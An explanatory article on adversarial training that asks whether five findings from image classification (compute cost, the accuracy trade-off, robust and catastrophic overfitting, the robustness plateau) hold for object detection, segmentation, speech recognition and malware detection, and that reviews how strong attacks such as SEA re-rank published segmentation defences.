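# Whether image-classification findings on adversarial training hold for detection, segmentation, speech and malware

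## Adversarial training, the five findings and the four other tasks

Adversarial training makes a machine-learning model harder to fool by training it on inputs altered, within set limits, to raise its loss as much as possible. The loss is a number that measures how far the model's output is from the right answer. The method responds to a weakness that Christian Szegedy and colleagues observed in deep neural networks in 2013. A change too faint for a person to notice can make a network misclassify an image it had classified correctly. Researchers call inputs altered in this way adversarial examples. In the lecture notes *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks* by Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues (2018), a network labels a photograph of a pig as an airliner after a little noise is added.

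The noise has to point in the right direction. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, explained why with a linear model, which multiplies each input value by a weight and adds the results. If an attacker shifts every input value by a small amount ε, up where the weight is positive and down where it is negative, the sum grows by εmn, where n is the number of input values and m is the average size of a weight. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. With an average weight size of 0.01 and a shift of 2/255 of the brightness range, the sum grows by about 12, which may well be enough to change the answer. Random noise of the same size raises the sum at some pixels and lowers it at others, so most of its effect cancels. Deep networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that their parts behave almost linearly,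 and the attack they derived from this argument works on deep networks too.

### The objective

Ordinary training looks for the weights that make the average loss small on examples as they come. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put an attacker inside that average:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\delta\in S} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big]$$

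Here θ stands for the model's weights, x for an input, y for its correct label, 𝒟 for the distribution of examples, δ for an alteration and L for the loss. S is the perturbation set, which contains the alterations that the attacker may make. For each example, the inner maximum is the highest loss that any permitted alteration can cause. The formula's solution is the set of weights that minimizes the average of these worst-case losses over all examples.

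Searching for the worst alteration (the inner maximization) amounts to attacking the model, and choosing the weights (the outer minimization) amounts to training it. If the true worst-case loss on an example is low enough, no permitted alteration of it can fool the model. In practice, training uses an approximate search, and a poor search can miss harmful alterations.

For images, S usually allows each pixel value to change by at most ε, written ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε. A less common choice limits the Euclidean length of the whole change (the ℓ2 norm). The objective doesn't require a small-norm limit of either kind. The lecture notes also list small rotations and translations, and advise choosing the set to suit the problem. The same objective can therefore be used for malware, where a small norm means little.

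Training then repeats a loop in which the program draws a batch of examples, searches for a damaging alteration of each one while holding the weights fixed, and updates the weights using the loss on the altered examples. The mathematical support for this is Danskin's theorem, under which the gradient of a maximum equals the gradient of the underlying function at the maximizing point. Deep networks do not meet the theorem's conditions, and the search does not find the exact maximum, so the support for the loop is mainly experimental.

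Goodfellow and colleagues gave clean and altered examples equal weight in the loss, while the objective above includes only altered ones. *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training on Malware Classifiers* (Bostani, Cortellazzi and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes adversarial training from adversarial retraining, a simpler procedure that adds the output of an attack to the initial training set. Adversarial training repeats the attack during training, each time against the current weights.

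### FGSM and PGD

Goodfellow and colleagues introduced the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM, which approximates the inner maximization in one step:

$$x' = x + \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

The attacker first passes the image through the network and computes the loss against the correct label. Backpropagation normally computes how the loss depends on the weights, but the attacker continues it back to the pixels to find whether increasing or decreasing each pixel value would raise the loss. FGSM keeps only that direction, discards the size of the gradient and moves all the values at once by the full ε. On a simple linear classifier, this gives exactly the worst alteration possible within the ε limit. On a deep network, the gradient can change along the way, so a direction that raises the loss at the start of the step may no longer do so by the end. *Towards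 Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) describes FGSM as an attack designed for speed rather than for the best result.

Projected gradient descent, or PGD, takes several smaller steps of size α and recomputes the gradient after each:

$$\delta \leftarrow \mathrm{clip}_{[-\epsilon,\,\epsilon]}\big(\delta + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_{\delta} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\big)$$

The search begins at the original image or at a random point in the box. Each step moves every value by α in the direction that raises the loss, then returns any value that has left the box to its edge. This return is the projection in the name. For example, with ε = 8/255 and α = 2/255, a pixel that starts at 100 on the 0 to 255 scale reaches 108 after four steps if the gradient points upward every time. A fifth step would take it to 110, so the projection returns it to 108. If the gradient reverses after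 two steps, the pixel moves back toward 100, which FGSM cannot do because it takes only one step. The number after the name is the number of steps, so PGD-10 takes ten. Attackers often repeat the search from several random starting points and keep the most damaging result.

How close PGD comes to the true maximum has to be tested by experiment. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues ran it from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. The final losses for each image lay close together, without outliers. They acknowledged that isolated points with a much higher loss could still exist, but conjectured that attacks using only gradients would not find points with significantly higher loss. This is a good reason to trust PGD on small images inside a box of pixel values, but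 much weaker evidence for other kinds of input or perturbation set.

### The five findings

Studies of adversarial training report clean accuracy, which is performance on unaltered inputs, and robust accuracy, which is performance on inputs altered by a stated attack within a stated perturbation set. Experiments on image classifiers have produced five findings about these scores and the training itself.

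- Adversarial training costs far more computation than ordinary training, because it repeats a multi-step attack for every batch. Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, still gives this as the reason for seeking cheaper versions.
- Gains in robustness often come with lower clean accuracy than ordinary training would give. Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Alignment*, treat this trade-off as an open problem.
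- In robust overfitting, robust accuracy on test data falls during training while robust accuracy on the training data keeps rising. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, gave the effect its name, and *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) still lists it among the method's problems.
- In catastrophic overfitting, a model trained with a single-step attack suddenly loses its robustness to multi-step attacks, while its robustness to the single-step attack stays high. The term comes from Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*.
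- Robust accuracy reaches a plateau, beyond which more training, data or model size stops raising it noticeably. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) predicts such a plateau below perfect robustness.

The two kinds of overfitting are easy to confuse. Robust overfitting is a gap in performance between training and test data under the same attack, while catastrophic overfitting is a gap in performance between two attacks. The latter can appear within a single epoch (one pass through the training data).

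All five findings come from image classification, which is a simple setting. The classifier returns one label for the whole image, and an error is a wrong label. The attacker may change every pixel a little, and can use the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels to choose those changes. The other four tasks differ from this setting in different ways.

### Object detection

An object detector returns a list of objects whose length varies from image to image. *Towards Adversarially Robust Object Detection* (Zhang and Wang, 2019) describes each entry as a set of class probabilities and a bounding box with a position, width and height. A detector can give an object the wrong class, put its box in the wrong place, miss the object, or report one that is not there.

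Evaluators judge the position of a box by its intersection over union (IoU) with the correct box, which is the area the two boxes share divided by the area they cover together. Two boxes of 10 by 10 pixels, one shifted sideways by two pixels, share 80 pixels and cover 120, which gives an IoU of 0.67. With a shift of four pixels, the IoU drops to 0.43. Under the common threshold of 0.5, the box shifted by two pixels counts as correct, but the box shifted by four does not.

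Mean average precision (mAP) combines these judgements into one score. For each class, the evaluator sorts all detections in the test set by the detector's confidence and goes down the list from the most confident. Precision is the share of detections so far that are correct, and recall is the share of real objects found so far. A second box on the same object counts as a false alarm. The average precision for a class is the area under its curve of precision against recall, and mAP is the mean over all classes. Zhang and Wang use the 0.5 threshold. Some benchmarks also average over stricter thresholds, which gives the same detector a lower score.

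As with a classifier, the attacker may shift each pixel value by up to ε. A detector normally finishes by deleting redundant boxes, a step called non-maximum suppression. Training computes the loss and its gradient from the boxes before this step. The loss has one part for the classes and another for the positions. Zhang and Wang found that the gradients of the two parts are not fully aligned. Their version of adversarial training therefore takes one FGSM-style step for each part and trains on whichever altered image gives the higher total loss.

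### Semantic segmentation

A semantic segmentation model assigns a class, such as road or sky, to every pixel of an image. Each misclassified pixel is an error, so one image can contain thousands of errors. Pixel accuracy is the share of pixels the model classifies correctly.

That score can hide complete failure on small objects, which is why researchers usually also report mean intersection over union (mIoU). Croce, Singh and Hein (2023), in *Towards Reliable Evaluation and Fast Training of Robust Semantic Segmentation Models*, define the IoU of a class s as

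$$\mathrm{IoU}_s = \frac{TP_s}{TP_s + FP_s + FN_s}$$

where TP counts the pixels correctly given class s, FP the pixels wrongly given it, and FN the pixels of that class given some other label. The counts run over the whole test set, and mIoU is the average over classes. Suppose that 90% of all pixels show sky and 10% show birds, and that a model labels everything as sky. Its pixel accuracy is 90%. Its IoU is 0.9 for sky and zero for birds, so its mIoU is only 45%.

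The attacker may again shift every pixel value by a small amount. Segmentation studies commonly exclude background pixels from training or from the score. Croce and colleagues include a background class in training, arguing that a real attacker would change the background too.

An attacker can follow the gradient of a differentiable loss summed over all pixels, but the search is harder than for a classifier because a single alteration has to change the predictions for 100,000 pixels or more. The attacker cannot target the mIoU score directly in this way, because it depends on the predictions for all test images together. Croce and colleagues replace it with an upper bound. Dropping false positives (FP) from the denominator of the IoU fraction for class s can only raise the fraction, and turns it into the accuracy on class s, which the attacker can calculate image by image and try to lower.

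### Speech recognition

A speech recognizer turns a recording into text. It is usually scored by word error rate, which is the smallest number of word substitutions, deletions and insertions that turns the correct transcript into the model's output, divided by the number of words in the correct transcript. If the speaker says "turn the kitchen light off" and the model outputs "turn kitchen lights off now", it has deleted "the", changed "light" to "lights" and added "now". Three errors divided by five words gives a rate of 60%. A lower rate is better, and the rate can exceed 100% when the model adds many words.

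The attacker may add faint noise to a speech recording. Like an image, a recording is a series of numbers, often 16,000 per second, so the attacker can compute the gradient of the transcript loss with respect to the sound wave and use PGD with little modification. *Hear No Evil* (Das and Chau, 2022) limits the Euclidean length of the whole change rather than the change to each value.

Das and Chau study targeted attacks, in which the attacker picks a sentence and tries to make the model output it. Here PGD lowers the loss for the attacker's sentence instead of raising the loss for the correct one. Das and Chau measure the word error rate against the attacker's sentence, so a high rate means that the attack failed. Untargeted attacks, which aim at any wrong transcript, are usually scored against the correct text, and there a high rate means that the attack worked.

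### Malware detection

A malware detector scores how likely a program file is to be malicious and raises an alarm if the score is above a threshold. A higher threshold means fewer false alarms on harmless files but more missed malicious ones. The attacker in these studies usually wants to make malicious files pass as harmless.

Accuracy is a poor guide here because a scanner in normal use handles mostly harmless files. *Bytes to Threats* (Eljamal and Hendawi, 2026) reports 98.35% accuracy for its detector, with false alarms on 1.94% of harmless files. On a million harmless files, that would mean 19,400 false alarms. A stricter measure is the true positive rate, the share of malicious files the detector catches, at a fixed false positive rate. The evaluator first sets the threshold so that, for instance, only 0.1% of harmless files trigger an alarm. *Adversarial Training for Raw-Binary Malware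 Classifiers* (Lucas, Pai and colleagues) describes the true positive rate at a 0.1% false positive rate as a standard measure in the field.

Many malware detectors use features chosen by experts, such as the libraries a program imports or the text strings it contains. Others, including Eljamal and Hendawi's, take the raw bytes of the file. This leads to a distinction between the problem space, which consists of the actual program files, and the feature space, which consists of the numbers the classifier computes its answer from. Image classification has no close parallel. Bostani and colleagues write the step from file to feature vector as a function, and note that it is neither differentiable nor invertible. An attacker who finds a change to the numbers that fools the classifier therefore has no formula for turning the changed numbers back into a program.

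Some changes to a program's feature vector match no working program. For example, one feature may record whether an app requests internet access. Setting it to zero for spyware that sends data over the internet gives a valid vector, but the spyware couldn't send data without that permission. A realizable adversarial example is an altered program that still runs and does what the original did. Adversarial training for malware can use such programs, or it can use only feature vectors, often under a norm limit like the one for images. Using only feature vectors is simpler, but part of the training may then go into resisting files that nobody could build.

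Raw bytes do not remove the difficulty, as changing a single value illustrates. Raising a grey pixel from 100 to 102 on the scale from 0 to 255, a change of 2/255, makes it very slightly lighter. All the values from 98 to 102 are valid shades of nearly the same grey, and the picture still shows the same thing.

A byte in a Windows program can also have the value 100. In ordinary text encoding this is the letter "d", and it might belong to "ReadFile", the name of a function that the program imports from the operating system. Adding two gives 102, the letter "f". The program then tries to import "ReafFile", which does not exist, and fails to start. Elsewhere in the file, a byte with the same value might be part of an instruction, an address or a picture, and the same change would have a different effect. Raff, Barker and colleagues (2017), who designed a detector for raw bytes, pointed out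 in *Malware Detection by Eating a Whole EXE* that a byte's meaning depends on its context, so bytes with close values do not necessarily have similar meanings.

A limit on malware attacks therefore has to be based on how a change affects the program. Lucas and colleagues allow an attack to add bytes that do not affect how the program runs and to replace instructions with others that have the same effect. Some of their attacks also limit how much the file may grow. These rules can allow a large change in one byte's value while forbidding a change of a single step in another's.

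For the same reason, an attacker cannot simply follow the gradient. Raff and colleagues' detector first converts each byte into a list of learned numbers, and there is a gradient with respect to those numbers. But a small step along it generally leads to a point that corresponds to no byte, and even a valid byte may break the program. The attacker can still use the gradient to find promising permitted changes, but each altered file must remain a working program. FGSM and PGD move every input value freely inside a box, so they have no direct equivalent for program files.

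## Three views of why the findings hold

Researchers train malware detectors adversarially despite these obstacles. Whether the five findings should hold for malware, detection, segmentation or speech depends on what causes them in image classification. On the min-max view, they follow from the training objective itself, in which each update trains the model on the worst alteration a search finds. On the small-norm view, they depend on attackers changing images by small continuous amounts, with a gradient to follow, and within a bound too tight to change the correct label. On the combination view, they depend on the particular combination of data, features, model, training settings and evaluation, so they can differ between two experiments on the same task.

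### The min-max view

The argument is simplest for compute. With PGD-10, the inner maximization takes ten extra forward and backward passes through the network for every batch. Other searches take more or less compute than this, but all of them add some, whatever the input is.

The other findings take more theory to explain. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) studies an artificial task with two classes, y = +1 and y = −1. Each input has d values drawn from a normal distribution with mean yθ and standard deviation σ. The learner does not know θ, whose entries have a typical size of 1. The noise σ can be as large as a constant times d^(1/4), so a single value reveals little about the class, but many values together reveal a lot. One labelled example (x, y) is enough to build a linear classifier with at most 1% error, using yx as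 the weights.

Now let an attacker shift every value by up to ε. Except where ε is so small that one example still suffices, the number of examples n needed for low robust error satisfies

$$\frac{c}{\log d} \;\le\; \frac{n}{\varepsilon^2\sqrt{d}} \;\le\; c'$$

where c and c′ are constants and ε is at most 1/4. For a fixed ε, the need for data therefore grows roughly as the square root of the number of input values.

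For example, when d = 10,000, σ = 5 and each entry of θ is +1 or −1, the classifier built from one example gives new examples an average score of 10,000 in the correct direction, with a standard deviation of about 2,600, so it is almost always right. But its weights are mostly noise, with an average size of about 4. An attacker who shifts every value by 0.25 against those weights lowers the score by 0.25 × 10,000 × 4 = 10,000, and the classifier then fails on about half of all examples. Averaging four examples halves the noise in the weights, so the same attack lowers the score by only about 5,400 and the classifier is nearly always right despite it.

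The lower limit on n applies to every learning algorithm, not only linear ones. With too few examples, even an ideal learner has only a weak estimate of θ. If no entry of that estimate is larger than ε, the attacker can subtract the estimate from the positive examples and add it to the negative ones, and the learner can then no longer tell the classes apart.

Schmidt and colleagues found a similar pattern in real images. On SVHN, a dataset of more than 600,000 pictures of house numbers, clean accuracy peaked with far fewer training images than robust accuracy did. On CIFAR-10, their network learned to classify the training images correctly even under attack, but its robust accuracy on test images was 47%, about 50 points lower than on the training images. They suggested that CIFAR-10 may be too small to train a standard convolutional network robustly, which would help explain both robust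 overfitting and the plateau.

Later work has qualified the argument. *Sample Complexity of Adversarially Robust Linear Classification on Separated Data* (2020) proves a similar gap for linear classifiers under any ℓp norm, but only when the classes are barely far enough apart. With a wider separation, the number of examples needed no longer depends on d. *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2019) shows that the extra examples in the Gaussian task need no labels, because a classifier can learn from labels it has assigned itself.

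However, more data would not help if the most accurate features were also the easiest to manipulate. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, built a task with this property. One strong feature equals the label y, which is +1 or −1, with probability p, and has the opposite sign otherwise. Each of d weak features has mean ηy and standard deviation 1, where η is small.

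With p = 0.95, d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, a single weak feature is almost useless, but the average of all 10,000 has mean 0.03y and standard deviation 0.01, so its sign gives the correct label 99.9% of the time. An attacker with ε = 0.06 can shift every weak feature toward the wrong class. The average then has mean −0.03y, and its sign is correct only 0.1% of the time. The same shift cannot change the sign of the strong feature, so a classifier that uses only this feature has 95% accuracy with or without the attack.

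No classifier can combine the advantages of both. Suppose one reaches 99% clean accuracy. In five of every 100 examples the strong feature is wrong, and the classifier can afford only one error, so in at least four of those five it must follow the weak features against the strong one. After the attack, the 95 examples with a correct strong feature show the same conflict, but now the weak features are wrong. The classifier follows them at least four times in five and gets at most 19 of the 95 right. In the remaining five examples, both kinds of feature point to the wrong class. In general, a classifier with clean accuracy of at least 1 − δ has

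$$\text{robust accuracy} \;\le\; \frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta$$

whenever ε is at least 2η. Unlimited data would not change this. The proof does assume that the robust feature is imperfect and that the attacker can shift all the weak features at once.

Tsipras and colleagues explicitly take the min-max view of clean accuracy, though they say only that the trade-off "may in fact be an inevitable consequence" of two different goals. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, replied that real image classes do not overlap in a way that makes the trade-off inevitable. They measured the distance between two images as the largest difference at any single pixel value. In CIFAR-10, no two training images of different classes were closer than 0.212, about seven times the usual ε of 0.031. If classes are at least 2r apart, a classifier that assigns each point to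 the nearest class makes no errors and resists every change smaller than r. Yang and colleagues therefore call the trade-off "not intrinsic" and blame current training methods. Their proof shows that such a classifier exists, but building it requires knowing where the classes lie, and Schmidt and colleagues' result concerns how much data is needed to learn this.

Recent theory suggests that the flexibility of the model matters too. Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026), in *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training*, allow a two-class classifier to draw any boundary. They prove that, under mild conditions on the data and for any norm, adversarial training moves the ideal boundary by at most a constant times √ε, or a constant times ε if the boundary is smooth. *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian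 Mixtures* (2026) concerns a much more restricted kind of model, in which adversarial training lowers clean accuracy by a fixed amount even with unlimited data, except in one special case.

For robust overfitting, Xiao, Fan and colleagues (2022), in *Stability Analysis and Generalization Bounds of Adversarial Training*, found a possible cause in the inner maximum. As the weights change, the worst alteration can jump from one place to another, so the gradient can jump as well. For convex losses, they bound the expected gap between test and training loss by

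$$L\Big(2L_z\,\varepsilon + \frac{2L}{n}\Big)\sum_{t=1}^{T}\alpha_t$$

where L limits how fast the loss changes with the weights, L_z limits how fast its gradient changes with the input, n is the number of training examples and α_t is the size of training step t. In ordinary training ε is zero, and the bound shrinks as n grows. In adversarial training, the term with ε remains however large n is, and it grows with every step. Hosseini, Cao and Sayed (2025), in *Stability and Generalization of Adversarial Diffusion Training*, derived the same dependence on ε and training length for several learners that train together. The pattern also fits CIFAR-10, where *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* reports milder robust overfitting at ε = 2/255 than at larger values. But the losses of deep networks are not convex, and an upper bound cannot prove that the gap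 will actually be large.

Catastrophic overfitting may come from a different weakness in the objective. In *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017) pointed out that a single-step attack follows the model's own gradient, so the weights determine the attack as well as the defence. The model can therefore reach a low training loss either by making every permitted alteration harmless or by making the loss curve so sharply around each image that a single step misses the harmful alterations. They found that a single-step attack produced 19% of the highest loss a multi-step attack could find on an ordinary image classifier, and 7% on one trained on the single-step attack. The argument is not specific to images, but it requires an attack that uses so little computation that the model can defeat it in this way.

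### The small-norm view

The arguments for the min-max view rely on an attacker who can change every input value a little. In the example from Tsipras and colleagues, the attack works because 10,000 tiny shifts add up. An attacker who could shift only 100 of the weak features by 0.06 would barely lower the average of all 10,000, from 0.03 to 0.0294. Schmidt and colleagues also assume a small shift in every value, and leave rotations and other kinds of change to future work. The bound from Xiao and colleagues requires a distance between inputs and a loss that changes smoothly over that distance.

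Small changes to images have three properties that bear on the findings. Pixel values are continuous (or nearly so), which lets PGD take small steps in any direction. A single backward pass gives the gradient for every pixel, which keeps the inner maximization computationally manageable and makes single-step training possible. The correct label also stays the same throughout the perturbation set, so training on altered images does not teach the model wrong answers. The distances Yang and colleagues measured support this last assumption for the usual values of ε.

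Lucas and colleagues say that adversarial training with FGSM or PGD relies on explicit gradients and on continuous inputs where small changes are unlikely to be noticeable, and that neither assumption applies to malware classification. One of the attacks they study, named after Kreuk, still applies FGSM to the learned numbers that represent the bytes in parts of the file that do not run. It then replaces each result with the nearest real byte, and repeats the process because changing one byte can alter the gradient for another. Lucas and colleagues state the premise of the small-norm view, but they do not conclude that the five findings fail for malware.

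If this view is right, the findings should hold for detection, segmentation and speech recognition, because their inputs can be changed continuously by small amounts and gradients can be computed with respect to those inputs. The findings should not hold for malware detection.

An early comparison of segmentation with classification complicates this prediction. In *On the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models to Adversarial Attacks*, Arnab, Miksik and Torr (2017) attacked eight segmentation architectures with FGSM and multi-step attacks, and reported that some results from classification did not transfer. Mądry and colleagues had found that small networks were the most vulnerable among normally trained classifiers. But on Cityscapes, a dataset of road scenes, Arnab and colleagues found that networks of 1.5 and 30.1 megabytes were often about as robust as one of 512.6 megabytes. Contrary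 to expectation, large single-step attacks also seemed to do more damage there than multi-step attacks.

These networks had received no adversarial training, and they differed in design as well as size, so the comparison does not test any of the five findings directly. It still counts against the simplest form of the small-norm view. The attacks were small-norm changes to images, as in classification, so something else must explain the different results.

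### The combination view

Bostani and colleagues state this view outright, though only for Android malware. In the November 2025 revision of their study, they argue that the success of adversarial training depends on how the data, feature representation, classifier and training settings interact, and that weak evaluations have led earlier researchers to conclusions that do not generalize. Applying this argument to the other tasks is an extrapolation, but studies of image classifiers provide some support for it.

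Some of that support comes from a second artificial task that Schmidt and colleagues designed, in which every input value is either +1 or −1 and matches its class's pattern slightly more often than not. Again, one example is enough for good clean accuracy, and linear classifiers need many more for good robust accuracy. But a classifier that first rounds each value to the nearer of +1 and −1 undoes any shift smaller than 1, so one example is enough for robustness too. The extra need for data disappears even though the objective and the type of attack are the same as in the Gaussian task.

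Schmidt and colleagues tested the same idea on real images by adding a rounding layer to their networks. The layer significantly reduced the number of images needed for robust training on MNIST, whose digits are nearly black and white, but made no significant difference on CIFAR-10.

Clean accuracy can also fall for reasons specific to the data and the model. Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*, studied linear regression in which a perfectly accurate and robust solution exists and every altered example has a correct label. Suppose that the true weights of two inputs are 1 and 0, and that the original data don't constrain either. A learner that picks the smallest weights that fit the data sets both to 0. If it is then given a correct example in which both inputs and the output equal 1, it sets both weights to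 0.5. This moves the first weight closer to its true value and the second further away. If the second input has more than three times the variance of the first in the population, the total error goes up.

Raghunathan and colleagues' argument requires only that alterations preserve the label, and their examples include changing pixels slightly and replacing words with synonyms. They attribute the higher clean error of adversarial training to a shortage of data combined with the learner's bias toward small weights, so more data should help. On CIFAR-10, they found that the gap in clean error between adversarial and ordinary training narrowed as the training set grew. Tsipras and colleagues had reported the opposite trend. Adversarial training raised clean accuracy when there were few training images and lowered it when there were many, most clearly on MNIST.

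Changing one training setting can also alter the trade-off between clean and robust accuracy. Yang and colleagues combined PGD-based adversarial training with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training. On SVHN, clean accuracy rose from 91.68% to 93.05% and robust accuracy from 54.17% to 57.90%. On CIFAR-10, clean accuracy rose from 83.51% to 85.20%, but robust accuracy fell from 43.51% to 43.07%.

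Robust overfitting may also occur only under certain conditions. *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* (2026) proves for a small two-layer model that fitting the training data perfectly need not harm robust performance on test data. The outcome depends on the strength of the signal relative to the noise and on the size of the perturbation.

Robustness can also differ widely between datasets within segmentation. Under FGSM with a shift of 32 on the 0 to 255 scale, the segmentation network PSPNet kept 27.9% of its clean IoU on Pascal VOC, a collection of internet photographs, but only 2.5% on Cityscapes. Arnab and colleagues suspected that a property of the dataset explained the gap.

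The combination view's weakness is that it can explain almost any result after the fact. To be testable, it has to predict that changing the dataset, model or settings within one task will alter a finding as much as moving to another task does. If a finding holds for every reasonable choice of dataset, model and settings within a task but changes between tasks, the combination view is wrong about that finding.

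### What each view predicts

Different views can be right about different findings. Catastrophic overfitting, for instance, may require both a model that can defeat its own training attack and a gradient that makes a single-step attack possible. Few of the authors made predictions for other tasks, so most entries in the table are inferences from their arguments.

| Finding | Min-max view | Small-norm view | Combination view |
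|---|---|---|---|
| Higher training cost | Every task pays for an inner search. | Detection, segmentation and speech pay for a few extra gradient passes per batch. Malware has a different and probably higher cost. | Cost varies as much within a task as between tasks, depending on the attack and model. |
| Lower clean accuracy | All four tasks lose some, even with plentiful data, if their most accurate features are not robust. | Detection, segmentation and speech lose some. Malware detectors trained on working files need not. | The loss ranges from none to large within a task, depending on data, features and model. |
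| Robust overfitting | It appears in every task if training is long and data are limited. | It appears in detection, segmentation and speech, and worsens as ε grows. There is no reason to expect it for program files. | It comes and goes within a task as the dataset, ε or training settings change. |
| Catastrophic overfitting | It can appear wherever a model can weaken the cheap attack used to train it. | It requires a single gradient step on continuous inputs, so training on program files should not produce it. | Some single-step training runs collapse and others on the same task do not, depending on settings. |
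| Robustness plateau | Every task reaches one below its clean performance, and raising it takes much more data. | Detection, segmentation and speech level off as image classifiers do. For malware, the level depends on which file changes are possible. | No task has a single ceiling. The level moves with the data, features, model and evaluation. |

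## Whether robustness scores can be compared across tasks

Most of the predictions in the table concern robust accuracy. An attack on a deep network can miss harmful alterations, so the score under attack is only an upper limit on the model's true robustness. If a segmentation model keeps 30% of its pixels correct under one attack and a classifier keeps 30% of its images correct under another, the two may be equally robust, or a stronger attack might reduce the segmentation score to zero. Testing the three views across tasks therefore requires a strong attack in every task. In segmentation and malware detection, researchers have re-tested published defences with stronger attacks and found that several of the original scores were far too high.

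### Why ordinary attacks are weak in segmentation

The obvious way to attack a segmentation model is to run PGD on the sum of the losses for all pixels. The usual loss is cross-entropy, −log p, where p is the probability the model gives to the correct class. Cross-entropy works well against classifiers but badly against segmentation models, for a reason Croce and colleagues explained. Each pixel's influence on the total gradient depends on how strongly its loss responds to the model's raw score for the correct class. For cross-entropy, the size of this response is 1 − p, which is 0.1 for a pixel that the model classifies correctly with p = 0.9 and 0.99 for a pixel that the attack has already flipped to a wrong class, with p = 0.01.

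Suppose an attack on a segmentation model has caused it to misclassify 90,000 of an image's 100,000 pixels. If each misclassified pixel has a response of 0.99 and each remaining pixel has a response of 0.1, the totals are 89,100 and 1,000. The attack's next step then almost entirely increases the error on pixels that are already misclassified, which cannot lower the score. Attacks on image classifiers don't have this problem, because a classifier makes only one prediction per image.

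Croce and colleagues' Segmentation Ensemble Attack, or SEA, uses three losses that direct the search toward pixels the model still classifies correctly:

$$L_{\mathrm{JS}} = D_{\mathrm{JS}}(\mathbf{p}\,\|\,\mathbf{e}_y), \qquad L_{\mathrm{MCE}} = \mathbb{1}[\hat{y}=y]\,(-\log p_y), \qquad L_{\mathrm{Bal}} = \frac{1}{N_y}\,\mathbb{1}[\hat{y}=y]\,(-\log p_y)$$

Here **p** is the model's list of class probabilities for a pixel, **e**_y is the list with 1 for the correct class y and 0 elsewhere, ŷ is the class the model predicts, and N_y is the number of pixels of class y in the training images.

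- The Jensen-Shannon divergence, D_JS, measures how far two lists of probabilities lie apart. It never exceeds log 2, or about 0.69, whereas cross-entropy has no upper limit. Its response fades to zero as p approaches zero. For the two pixels above, it is about 0.034 at p = 0.9 and 0.023 at p = 0.01, so the flipped pixel no longer dominates.
- Masked cross-entropy ignores every pixel that the model already gets wrong. The drawback is that nothing then keeps a flipped pixel wrong, and the attack can oscillate as pixels flip back.
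- The balanced version also divides by N_y, so a pixel from a rare class counts for more than a pixel of sky. It targets the upper bound on mIoU.

SEA runs 300 steps with each of its three losses. Croce and colleagues noticed that searches at a fixed ε sometimes got stuck, so SEA starts with a limit of 2ε, tightens it to 1.5ε and finishes at ε. For pixel accuracy, it keeps the most damaging of the three results for each image. For mIoU, the most damaging result for one image depends on the results chosen for the others, so SEA swaps results image by image until the score stops falling.

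How much a stronger attack lowers measured accuracy depends on ε. Croce and colleagues tested one adversarially trained model on Pascal VOC with SEA and two earlier segmentation attacks, CosPGD and SegPGD. At ε = 4/255, the model's pixel accuracy was 89.0% under CosPGD, 88.7% under SegPGD and 88.6% under SEA. At 12/255, the figures were 56.6%, 45.3% and 28.1%, respectively. An evaluator who used only CosPGD would conclude that robustness declines much more slowly with ε than it does.

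SEA still gives only an upper limit on a model's robustness. All its attacks use gradients, and Croce and colleagues warn that it could overestimate the robustness of models that resist attack through gradient masking, which makes their gradients uninformative.

### Published segmentation defences under stronger attacks

DDC-AT, a defence by Xu and colleagues, adds extra branches to a segmentation network during training and fills half of each batch with altered images. Croce and colleagues tested a published DDC-AT model with 92.8% pixel accuracy on clean Pascal VOC images. The SEA attack reduced its accuracy to 0.2% at ε = 2/255 and 0.0% at 8/255, whereas the CosPGD attack had reduced it to 7.1% and 4.5%.

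Halmosi and Jelasity (2023), in *On Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models*, had reached a similar conclusion on Cityscapes with different attacks. They limited changes to 0.03 of the brightness range, slightly less than 8/255. One of their attacks, CIRA+, raises the output loss while pushing the network's internal features toward a random direction. The last column below uses each image's lowest score under any of the attacks.

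| Training | Clean mIoU (%) | PGD, 6 steps | PGD, 120 steps | Worst of all attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 74.6 | 2.1 | 0.64 | 0.36 |
| DDC-AT | 71.70 | 28.70 | 14.28 | 0.51 |
| PGD, half of each batch altered | 69.00 | 25.80 | 14.66 | 0.68 |
| PGD, whole batch altered | 42.47 | 19.01 | 11.32 | 10.13 |

With six-step PGD, DDC-AT looks like the best defence and training only on altered images looks like the worst. Using 120 steps lowers the scores but still puts training only on altered images last. Under the full set of attacks, however, the model trained only on altered images has an mIoU of 10.13%, and the other two have less than 1%. This reversal shows that one familiar attack can rank defences in the wrong order. Halmosi and Jelasity suspect that mixed batches teach a network to mask its gradients, which would stop PGD from finding harmful alterations that still exist.

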